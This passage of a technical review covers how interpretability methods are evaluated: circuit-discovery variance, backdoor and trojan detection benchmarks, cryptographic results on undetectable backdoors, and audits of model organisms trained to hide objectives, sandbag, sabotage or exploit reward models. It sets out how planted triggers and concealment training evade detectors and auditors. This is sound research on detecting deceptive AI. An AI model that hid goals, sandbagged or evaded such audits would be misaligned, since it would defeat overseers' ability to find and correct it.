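Multiplying step by step and adding the results gives the true effects, 2/3 for y₁ and 1 for y₂. EAP-IG instead multiplies the totals by the averages. It gives y₁ a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 and y₂ a score of 3 × 1/3 = 1, so it ranks the less important branch first. This example involves no sampling, so the wrong ranking is an approximation failure. Wu and colleagues replace EAP-IG with CEAP, which multiplies step by step. They prove that CEAP always orders branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, but only part of what a transformer does fits that description.

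The experiment measured resampling variance by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and comparing the resulting circuits, with each sentence template kept separate. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and often more. The remaining variation between samples is probably an estimation failure, which more prompts would reduce. The results show that CEAP is steadier, but not that it finds the right connections more often. A method that always returned the same circuit would have perfect overlap, and CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

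Rephrasing prompts can change the circuit in ways that noise doesn't explain. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested the same skill in different templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Noise in single-prompt circuits would have lowered the overlap within groups too.

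Another test applied the circuit for one prompt, "The senators like to watch television shows and", to a second prompt, "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12, and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07, but the first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22.

If templates use different circuits, then the search for a single circuit for subject–verb agreement is badly posed. Suppose template A relies on connection a, template B relies on connection b, and each connection has an effect of 1 on its own template and 0 on the other. Both templates also use connection c, with an effect of 0.5. In a dataset that is 60% A, the average scores are 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.5 for c, so a circuit made of the two highest-scoring connections contains a and c. In a dataset that is 60% B, it contains b and c. Both results are exact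 for their datasets, but they leave out the connection that the less common template relies on. A larger sample with the same mix would not fix this. The tester has to study one template at a time or allow a larger circuit that covers them all.

The variance study's average of 0.80 under paraphrasing looks inconsistent with almost no overlap between templates. This may be because it compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, where Wu and colleagues show the split most clearly. Low overlap also does not prove that the model computes the answer differently, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found interchangeable circuits with different connections. The swap between the senators and the teachers is more direct evidence of a real difference, but it is a single pair.

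A third kind of variance comes from the score. Wu and colleagues measure a circuit's unfaithfulness on one prompt as |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|, where Q is how much the output changes when the original prompt replaces the altered one. If the model's output changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.45, unfaithfulness is 0.1. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, the gap is still 0.05 but unfaithfulness is 5. Unfaithfulness on one real prompt reached about 80 at some circuit sizes. The extreme values mostly came from prompts on which the full model's output hardly changed, so they are poor evidence of a bad circuit.

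Wu and colleagues recommend adding up Q over all prompts before dividing. This keeps the ratio from exploding, but it lets errors on different prompts cancel. In the example, both totals are 0.51, so unfaithfulness is zero even though the circuit is wrong on both prompts. Averaging the size of the gap on each prompt, which gives 0.05 here, avoids both problems.

### Checks for separating the causes

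On a test bed with a known answer, the tester can plot error against sample size by running the tool several times on, say, 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 inputs and keeping everything else the same. If the error falls towards zero, the cause was a shortage of data. If it levels off above zero, the cause is the logic, a computational shortcut or a fixed rule such as a 5% test level. If it grows, the threshold may be higher than the real effect, as in the last row of the mouse's table.

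Rare behaviour can produce a false plateau. In the 11-bit network, a sample of 50 random inputs has a 95% chance of never triggering t, and a sample of 200 has an 82% chance, so the curve looks almost flat at first.

If the correct answer is unknown, the tester can plot the overlap between repeated runs instead. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) did this for image classifiers and found that overlap rose steadily with the number of images. That suggests a shortage of data caused much of the instability, although the runs could be converging on a wrong circuit.

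Keeping everything else the same takes some care. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the search software used only one batch of prompts, with 256 examples for the two smallest Pythia models and 64 for the largest. Comparing stability across those models would therefore also compare sample sizes.

A second check compares exact and approximate scores on the same inputs, so sampling can't explain any difference between them. A subset of the connections is enough for this check. Exact scores for 200 connections on 50 prompts take about 20,000 runs of the model. Some of the 200 should have scores close to the cutoff, where errors change which connections the circuit includes.

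For ordinary models, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend at least 100 bootstrap datasets and suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8. Two circuits of equal size have an index of 0.8 when they share about 89% of their connections. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap test, only GPT-2 on subject–verb agreement passed, with an index of 1.00. The others ranged from 0.33 to 0.69.

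They call the bar tentative, and it has clear weaknesses. The exact tie in the ten-connection example passes with a score of 0.91, and a tool that returned the whole network would score 1. The index also gives trivial and vital connections equal weight.

The result also depends on what varies between runs. *Certified Circuits* reports an average overlap of 0.973 across random seeds for a method that leaves out borderline components. Those seeds changed which examples the method randomly deleted from the dataset, whereas the seed in *Explanation Multiplicity* selects the prompts. A high overlap across random deletions from one dataset is weak evidence of how the circuit would change with a new dataset.

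The remaining check is to calculate how often a perfect method would fail under the same noise. Xun (2026) did this in *Evidence-Type Competition* for small language models trained to predict the effects of interventions in artificial worlds. In each test world, raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes the two negatively correlated. The model is given a few noisy records and predicts Y for five values of X. If the predictions slope downwards, the model has reversed the effect.

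Xun simulated an ideal method that fits a straight line to records of interventions. With one set of records per prediction, it got the direction wrong 26% of the time. Averaging the predictions over two, four and eight sets reduced this to 17%, 12% and 9%.

At a rate of 9%, a perfect method would reverse four or five of 50 worlds. A model given only records of interventions reversed four, so noise could account for all of them. A model given only passive observations reversed 29, and one given a mixture reversed 19, both far more than noise would be expected to produce. Without the averaging, a perfect method would have reversed about 13, and a count of 19 would occur by chance roughly 4% of the time.

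The model with four reversals matched the floor on one measure, but it gave no clear direction in another five worlds, and its predicted effects averaged only 42% of the true size.

A tester can calculate a floor for circuits the same way, by adding noise of the measured size to known scores. In the ten-connection example with a near tie, a method with sound logic and exact scores for each prompt would average 0.93 from 100 prompts. If a tool also scored 0.93, the shortage of data would be enough to explain its errors, but a score of 0.56 would mean it had some other problem.

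## Backdoor detectors tested on planted triggers

Backdoor detectors can go through the same series of tests as circuit discovery methods, but researchers know different things about the test models in advance. They usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair a trigger with an unwanted response. They then know which models have a backdoor, what sets it off and what it does, but not how the model gets from the trigger to the response. With a planted circuit, they know that mechanism from the start.

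*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse autoencoder features distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, but features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the output language. A detector can therefore pass a test on planted triggers without having found the mechanism that switches the language.

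Even the list of triggers can be incomplete, because training on one trigger often creates others. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, such as |DEPLO, can activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses. A detector that returns one of these strings has found a working trigger, but it scores badly if the benchmark accepts only the planted one.

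### Planted triggers in images

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, started in 2020 and is named after "trojan", another word for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme's triggers became harder to find. In the early rounds, the evaluators pasted a coloured polygon onto a traffic sign and trained a classifier to misread the sign. Later triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. Some changed the tint of the whole picture, which undermines detectors that look for a small patch.

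The teams mainly used two kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models with reference models for comparison, but is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds.

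False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two signs can look as if it has a backdoor, so the evaluators needed accurate networks for a meaningful test. Networks can also learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. A detector that reports one in a "clean" model has found a real weakness, but the answer key counts the report as a false alarm.

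*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether interpretability tools help people find triggers planted in an image classifier. The 12 triggers were four patches, such as a smiley; four styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain; and four ordinary objects, such as a fork. The patches and styles caused the wrong label in at least 82% of test images, but the objects did so in only 31% to 43%.

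One experiment tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch. Most had trouble beating a simple edge detector, which ignores the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, beat it consistently. The score was the correlation between the saliency map and the whole patch, so a map that highlighted only the eyes of a smiley patch could score lower even if the classifier used nothing else.

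Another experiment tested nine tools that generate images meant to reveal the trigger. A thousand people, in groups of 100, tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single tool raised the success rate above 50%, and none worked on the style triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition that set a new record on this benchmark. The third-placed entry, *TextCAVs* (2024), helped to identify all four of the competition's secret triggers. The organisers still concluded that it is hard to help people find triggers reliably.

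### Deciding whether there is a backdoor and recovering its trigger

A detector can recognise a backdoored model without finding the trigger. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that scored these tasks separately. In the detection track, half the networks had backdoors and entrants had to say which. In two other tracks, every network had a backdoor, and entrants had to name the label it produced in one and locate the patch that triggered it in the other.

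| Task | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a network has a backdoor (AUROC) | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the target label (accuracy) | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the patch (overlap) | 6.6% | 28.4% |

Overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area, so two patches of equal size score about 28% when each covers 44% of the other.

For most of the networks, the winning entry in the detection track calculated simple statistics of each layer's weights and trained a simple model to recognise backdoors from them, without needing triggers. The organisers had supplied 1,000 labelled networks for training, a collection that someone who downloads a single model would not have. The result therefore shows that the weights of these backdoored networks differed recognisably from those of clean networks made in the same way.

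The final round used backdoors designed to evade detection. The three baseline detectors scored between 49% and 60%, where 50% is chance, but the two best entries scored 100%. So a backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to find.

The 2023 challenge moved to language models and had two tasks, one of which was to recover the triggers from models known to have backdoors. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) is a winning team's account. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, ten for each of 100 target outputs, such as a harmful computer command. Entrants received all the target outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800.

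Each entrant's strings received two scores, one for how well they forced the model to produce the target outputs and one for how closely they resembled the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning entry on the smaller model scored 0.987 for forcing the outputs but only 0.167 for resemblance. Randomly chosen sentences would score between 0.14 and 0.17 for resemblance, because they share some words with the triggers by chance. The best teams could produce almost every target output, but nobody found the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the gap between the two scores widens as models grow, but this is still a hypothesis.

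Finding a string that produces unwanted output doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor either. In the challenge's other task, Straznickas and colleagues used the same kind of search to get unwanted output from an ordinary safety-trained Llama model. An auditor who finds such a string needs to compare it with what the same search finds in clean models.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Early TrojAI tests on language models were easier because the training left an obvious trace. When the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", a model given only "mercury" would supply the other two words. The evaluators later switched to backdoors that change the content of an answer, for example by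 adding an advertisement related to the question.

Microsoft's scanner uses similar leaks, which it elicits by prompting the model with special formatting tokens. It looks for a fixed response and for text that attracts the model's attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code.

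*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test bed of roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and matched clean models. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, and the mention of a particular person. The defender knows what behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

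Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. This picked out the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three gradient-based searches never recovered the trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that get past the model's safety training. No method found every backdoor, but Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion even if nobody finds the trigger.

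*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports another near miss like the one with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The backdoor in this case removes a model's safety restrictions when a prompt sits between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The detector found prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character, but these prompts did not activate the backdoor.

Another approach is to flag a trigger when it arrives, which can be useful even if the monitor doesn't reveal the trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that recognised, with an AUROC above 99%, when a model was about to misbehave, even when the probes were built without using the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms for a different method,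 but tested it on only one backdoored model.

### Four runs for one detector

To find out why a detector fails, the tester can first give it the planted trigger and then take information away in stages, as in the procedure for circuits. The model and the scoring stay the same in every run.

| What the detector gets | What a new failure means | Closest published run |
|---|---|---|
| The true trigger | The score doesn't respond to it, or ranks wrong triggers higher (an oracle failure) | The look-up by Hughes and colleagues; the saliency tests by Casper and colleagues |
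| Only the type of trigger, such as a single token or a square patch | The search misses a trigger that the score would recognise (an approximation failure) | The patch-location track described by Mazeika and colleagues |
| Unlimited clean inputs, but nothing about the trigger | The detector needs to know the type, or clean inputs don't contain the evidence it needs | The detection track described by Mazeika and colleagues |
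| A few clean inputs | There are too few data (an estimation failure) | None of these |

The look-up by Hughes and colleagues belongs in the top row because they added the true trigger to the list and inserted it in the right position. Its success shows that the score works, but not that a defender could find the trigger. If the trigger is a single token, a defender could test every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary on 150 prompts in 7.5 million runs. But the same vocabulary gives about 6 × 10^18 four-token phrases, far too many to test.

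The failure of the gradient searches is harder to diagnose because at least one of them also used a different score. It looked for five tokens that make the model likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is", whereas the look-up measured the unwanted behaviour itself. To find the cause, a tester could calculate the gradient search's score for the planted trigger. If the trigger scores higher than the jailbreak strings, the search missed it, and if it scores lower, the score is at fault.

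Straznickas and colleagues made a similar check in the 2023 challenge by starting their search at known triggers. The search should have stayed at a planted trigger if that trigger had the best score in its neighbourhood. It stayed for about 33% of the triggers in the smaller of the final models, and for only 5.5% in an earlier version. For the rest, it moved to a string that made the target output more likely, so a more thorough search would not have led back to the planted trigger. This is an oracle failure if the aim is to recover the trigger, although the score works well for producing the output.

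The difference between the two versions shows that the result also depends on how the organisers planted the triggers. They had trained the final models further to make unintended triggers harder to find.

Another competition had the opposite result. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a search for backdoor triggers that make safety-trained language models comply with harmful requests. Lower scores indicate a stronger effect. One planted trigger scored −7.135, the best entry −6.972, and prompts with no trigger 2.504. The planted trigger scored better than every entry, so the remaining gap came from the entrants' searches. The best entry also shared a few characters with the planted trigger.

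The 11-bit network is an example of the other runs. It outputs x0 unless the last ten bits are all 1, in which case it outputs the opposite. If the detector is given the fact that the trigger is a pattern in those ten bits, it can test all 3^10 = 59,049 patterns, with each bit set to 0, set to 1 or left alone. Only the full pattern of ten 1s makes the output wrong on every input, so a detector that misses it must have stopped searching too soon.

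Now suppose the detector isn't given the type of trigger but has all 2,046 inputs that don't contain it. The network outputs x0 on every one of them, just as a clean network would, so a detector that uses only outputs can't find the backdoor from clean data.

A detector that can look inside the network could flag any component that feeds into the output but stays at 0 on every clean input. With all the clean inputs, it flags only t, the component that causes the reversal. With five random clean inputs, there is a 1 in 32 chance that x0 is 0 in all of them, in which case the detector also flags the harmless components a and b. This is an estimation failure, which more inputs would fix.

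Entrants in the 2022 challenge could use the networks' original training data freely, so a shortage of clean inputs is unlikely to explain the poor results on locating patches. But the challenge did not test the same detector with different numbers of clean inputs, so it can't show how much data a detector needs.

### When computation is the limit

A detector can have a sound score and all the data it needs, yet still fail because the search would take too long. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this limit as a game between an attacker and a defender. Earlier cryptographic results show that an attacker can plant backdoors that no feasible inspection of the model alone would detect, so their game gives the defender a particular input to judge. It has four steps:

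1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f, which outputs 0 or 1, from a known class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces f with a backdoored function f* from the same class. The two must differ on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

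The defender can examine the function's full description and run it on random inputs. The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose an original function that already behaves unusually on the trigger. For instance, f could output 1 only on the trigger, while f* outputs 1 only on some other input. Replacing f with f* would then remove a backdoor instead of adding one, and the defender would see nothing unusual.

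With unlimited computation, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. When d is high, a function's outputs on some inputs are little help in predicting its outputs on others.

The defender predicts what the output would be without a backdoor. It labels a random sample of inputs with the function it received, learns from them to predict the output on the suspicious input, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual output, the defender reports a backdoor. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that it usually includes none of the altered ones.

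With enough repetitions, the proof limits the chance of error to about 15dε. If d is 100 and the backdoor changes at most one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), that is 0.15%. But if the attacker can change one of d inputs whose outputs are all independent, the defender can't learn anything about the changed output from the others, and so can't do much better than guess.

The results change when the defender must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Christiano and colleagues consider Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of logic gates, not the circuits studied in language models. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change such a circuit's output on a single input so that no polynomial-time defender does meaningfully better than guessing.

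A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game. ε is 2^−n because there are 2^n inputs of n bits, and d grows only polynomially, so dε shrinks towards zero. The failure is the extreme case of an approximation failure, in which every feasible shortcut fails. It comes from neither data nor logic, since the information is available and the voting strategy is sound.

Limited computation doesn't always help the attacker. A defender can efficiently defend any class of functions that it can efficiently learn, and sometimes defence is easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 20 with probability 2^−20. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the total probability of reaching a leaf at depth 20 or more is therefore at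 most about 0.1%.

A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to use a deep leaf. Suppose the backdoor changes the tree's output on at most a 2^−40 fraction of inputs. The trigger's depths in the original and backdoored trees must then add up to at least 40, or the trees would disagree on too many inputs. Because the trigger is random, its depth in the original tree is almost certainly below 20, in which case its depth in the backdoored tree must be above 20. The defender can run the tree once on an input and flag it if it reaches depth 20 or more.

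Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They also give an example that would defeat a simple version of it for logic formulas. An attacker can rewrite a backdoored formula that is wrong on only one input so that every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, and no gate looks unusual when the trigger arrives.

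Given these results, when a detector responds to the true trigger but never finds it, the search may need improvement, or there may be no feasible search that works on every model of that kind. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the disguise used in their proof, though they consider a less formal kind of obfuscation plausible. Access to the training process could also make detection feasible. In their proof, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the original function could easily spot the trigger.

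## Auditing tools tested on models with hidden behaviours

A backdoor detector looks for a trigger, but an auditor may face a model that has none. Such a model might flatter every user or favour one country whenever politics comes up. Researchers practise on model organisms, a term borrowed from biology for language models trained to have a known unwanted or unusual behaviour.

An audit can fail because the tool gathers poor evidence, or because the investigator, human or AI, looks in the wrong place or misreads the evidence. A test that records only whether the audit succeeded can't show which of these caused a failure.

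### How researchers make a model organism

Researchers mainly use demonstrations, synthetic documents or preference training to give models hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* uses the first two. For demonstrations, Sheshadri and colleagues told one model to act out a behaviour and trained the target model on the resulting conversations. Each training set had 3,000 of these and 3,000 ordinary conversations, so that the target would behave normally most of the time.

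For each behaviour, a model wrote 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed that behaviour in an AI called PRISM-4. The documents describe the behaviour without demonstrating it. After training on them, the target displays the behaviour when its instructions say it is PRISM-4.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without. It raises the probability of the first relative to the second. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

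A model organism may admit to its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any training in concealment, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9%. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers with the confession edited out or by a stronger method that also penalises the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways to instil them and two ways to conceal them gives 56 models.

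The experimenters know what they tried to put into a model, but training can add other things. Some of the first AuditBench models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the audit transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues sampled. The cause was a bug in the data for the stronger concealment method, in which an average of 11.2% of the training pairs presented a user's message as the desired response. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. As with natural trojans, an auditor who correctly reported the invented replies would have been marked wrong.

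### What the score counts

The investigator in AuditBench runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It makes ten guesses, and another model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. AuditBench runs 16 audits with each tool on each target model.

An agent with ten guesses can be right by luck. If it named flattery, self-promotion and emotional attachment every time, it would identify three of the 14 behaviours, or 21%, without examining any model. A simple control is to score the guesses from one model's audits against the other models' behaviours. If the guesses match those behaviours nearly as often as they match the model's own, the score reflects common guesses instead of evidence.

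Every AuditBench model also has a hidden behaviour to find, so false alarms don't lower the success rate. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that hide their abilities, and included harmless models in the test. Some of the harmless models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors flagged every harmless model and missed one that was hiding its abilities.

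### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known audit of this kind, an auditing game. The model in the game had learned to exploit faults in reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. The researchers trained it on synthetic documents describing about 50 supposed faults, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these faults, and afterwards trained it to hide the objective.

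Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, which the fourth team lacked. One unsuccessful team is too few to separate the effect of the missing data from the effect of its members' skill. The organisers could not swap the teams' resources and repeat the exercise, because by then everyone knew the answer.

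AI investigators can start afresh on each run. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and another stage combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The hidden objective was the same in both cases, so a good part of the single agent's lower success rate came from how it investigated. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may be higher than they would be on a new problem. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning in these runs, which fits the fourth team's failure.

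An audit's result can depend as much on the model as on the investigator. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from a different base, using preference training instead of reinforcement learning. They then tried two techniques that had worked on the original: asking the model to write the user's next message, and having it complete a text about "the assistant". These had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but almost never did on the replica.

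The replication took 100 samples with each technique. If the first technique still worked 1.2% of the time, 100 samples would contain no success about 30% of the time, so its failure could be due to too few samples. If the second still worked 11.4% of the time, it would have almost no chance of failing all 100 times, so its success rate must have dropped, even though the technique itself had not changed.

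### Which tools helped in AuditBench

The investigator could always chat with the target model. Sheshadri and colleagues then added one tool at a time:

| Added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated inputs | 53.2% |
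| Prefilling with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with no chat format. User sampling has the model write a user's message, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words. In the versions with generated inputs, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the results. Petri is an automated auditor that holds test conversations and summarises the most worrying ones. Honesty steering shifts the model's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest.

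Success rates varied widely among the 56 models. Across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the document-trained models with the weaker concealment, but in only 22.2% on the models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best beat it by only 2.1 percentage points.

Tools that use the model's activations helped mainly on the easiest group, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made a large difference in some cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. Ordinary chat revealed this in one audit out of 16, a sparse autoencoder in eight, and activation oracles in 14. Activation oracles describe a model's activations in words and are unrelated to oracle failures.

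### Separating the tool from the investigator

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The table shows part of the gap. The investigator kept its chat access in every test, so an ideal investigator could have ignored an unhelpful tool and done about as well without it. A score well below 35.5% therefore means the investigator handled the tool badly, even if the tool was also poor. For instance, four of the models have a hidden concern for animal welfare, which the agent found in 37 of 64 audits with Petri's summaries, compared with 60 by chat alone. Agents that read the summaries asked the target model about a third as many questions of their own. Honesty steering had a fault of its own, because steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

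The agent underused the three techniques in the second row of the table. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When a second model generated the inputs, text completion became the most successful tool in the comparison. Anyone who had tested only the version without the second model would have concluded that text completion was useless.

A tester can evaluate a tool separately from the investigator by giving the tool's output to a reader who already knows the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with a fixed batch of outputs from each tool. They gave a language model a description of the true behaviour, and it judged whether each output revealed the behaviour or pointed towards it closely enough for a follow-up to find it. Plenty of evidence in the outputs shows that the tool worked, while the investigator can't be faulted for missing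 the behaviour if even this reader finds nothing.

A reader who knows the hidden behaviour may see evidence of it in outputs that contain none, so the test needs a control. The tester can give the same reader the same outputs but name a false behaviour as the hidden one. If the reader accepts 30% of outputs as evidence of the true behaviour and 25% as evidence of the false one, most of the apparent evidence comes from the reader's expectations.

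The outputs should also come from the failed audits themselves. In AuditBench, the fixed batch for text completion came from asking the model 50 times to continue the single word "Dear", which an investigator agent might never do. If a reader who knows the hidden behaviour finds evidence in that batch but the agent fails, the agent may have misread its evidence or may never have obtained any. Reading the outputs from the agent's own audit would show which happened.

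The opposite test gives the investigator perfect evidence, such as ten conversations that plainly display the behaviour. An investigator that still gives the wrong answer needs improvement, whatever tool it uses. AuditBench contains something close to this test. One of its models becomes much more peppy as a conversation goes on, and Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents that read them reported sycophancy.

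Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a clearer case. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. It almost always flagged sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but identified only one saboteur in its overall report. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly.

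Averaging had hidden the evidence. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 for misbehaviour instead of 3, the average rises by only 0.06, which is easy to miss when the harmless models also behave erratically at times, as these did. More transcripts of the same kind would not change the average, so the solution was to look at the extreme scores.

A tester can also let the investigator choose from a list of the 14 behaviours instead of inventing a hypothesis. In one AuditBench audit, a sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems. The model's hidden behaviour was to write code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem, but the agents asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding. Giving them the list would show whether they had understood the evidence and failed only to form the hypothesis, or had not understood the evidence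 at all.

### One behaviour, many ways to train it

The differences between groups of AuditBench models could simply reflect how often the models show their behaviours. A model that shows its behaviour in 90% of relevant answers is easier to catch than one that shows it in 30%, and AuditBench did not match the models on this rate. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did match their models on it in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

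Each quirk was trained into models in seven ways. Six involved further training of a finished model on demonstrations, documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, called integrated training, repeated the preference stage of the model's original training with some of the data altered to favour the quirk, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

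They adjusted the amount and speed of training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often in relevant conversations. Almost all appeared at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's.

They also made 96 distilled models, or students, each of which learned from the ordinary outputs of a teacher model that already had the quirk. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, because a student built on the same base can pick up hidden signals from the teacher's text.

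The main comparison used four tools. Activation oracles and activation steering each produced evidence that another model used to guess the quirk. The logit lens translates activations at an intermediate layer into the words they favour, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for how later layers transform those activations. All four tools worked from differences between the audited model's activations and those of the model it came from, an advantage that real auditors often lack.

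With activation oracles, the average success rates were:

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven kinds | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from any trained teacher | 16.3% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on preferences | 5.6% |

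Integrated models were the hardest or second hardest to read for both activation oracles and steering, whichever quirk they had. The pattern was less consistent for the logit lens, where the integrated model with the taste for Italian food was an exception. The other kinds of training had no stable order of difficulty. One that made a quirk easy to read could make another hard, and changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking. Mixing in unrelated data, which an earlier study had recommended for making quirks less obvious, lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two comparisons, raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

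Random variation in training is unlikely to account for this. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake-baking models with the data in two other orders, and the scores changed little compared with the differences between kinds of training. Running a tool more times on one model organism would give a more precise score for that organism, but little information about how the tool would score on another.

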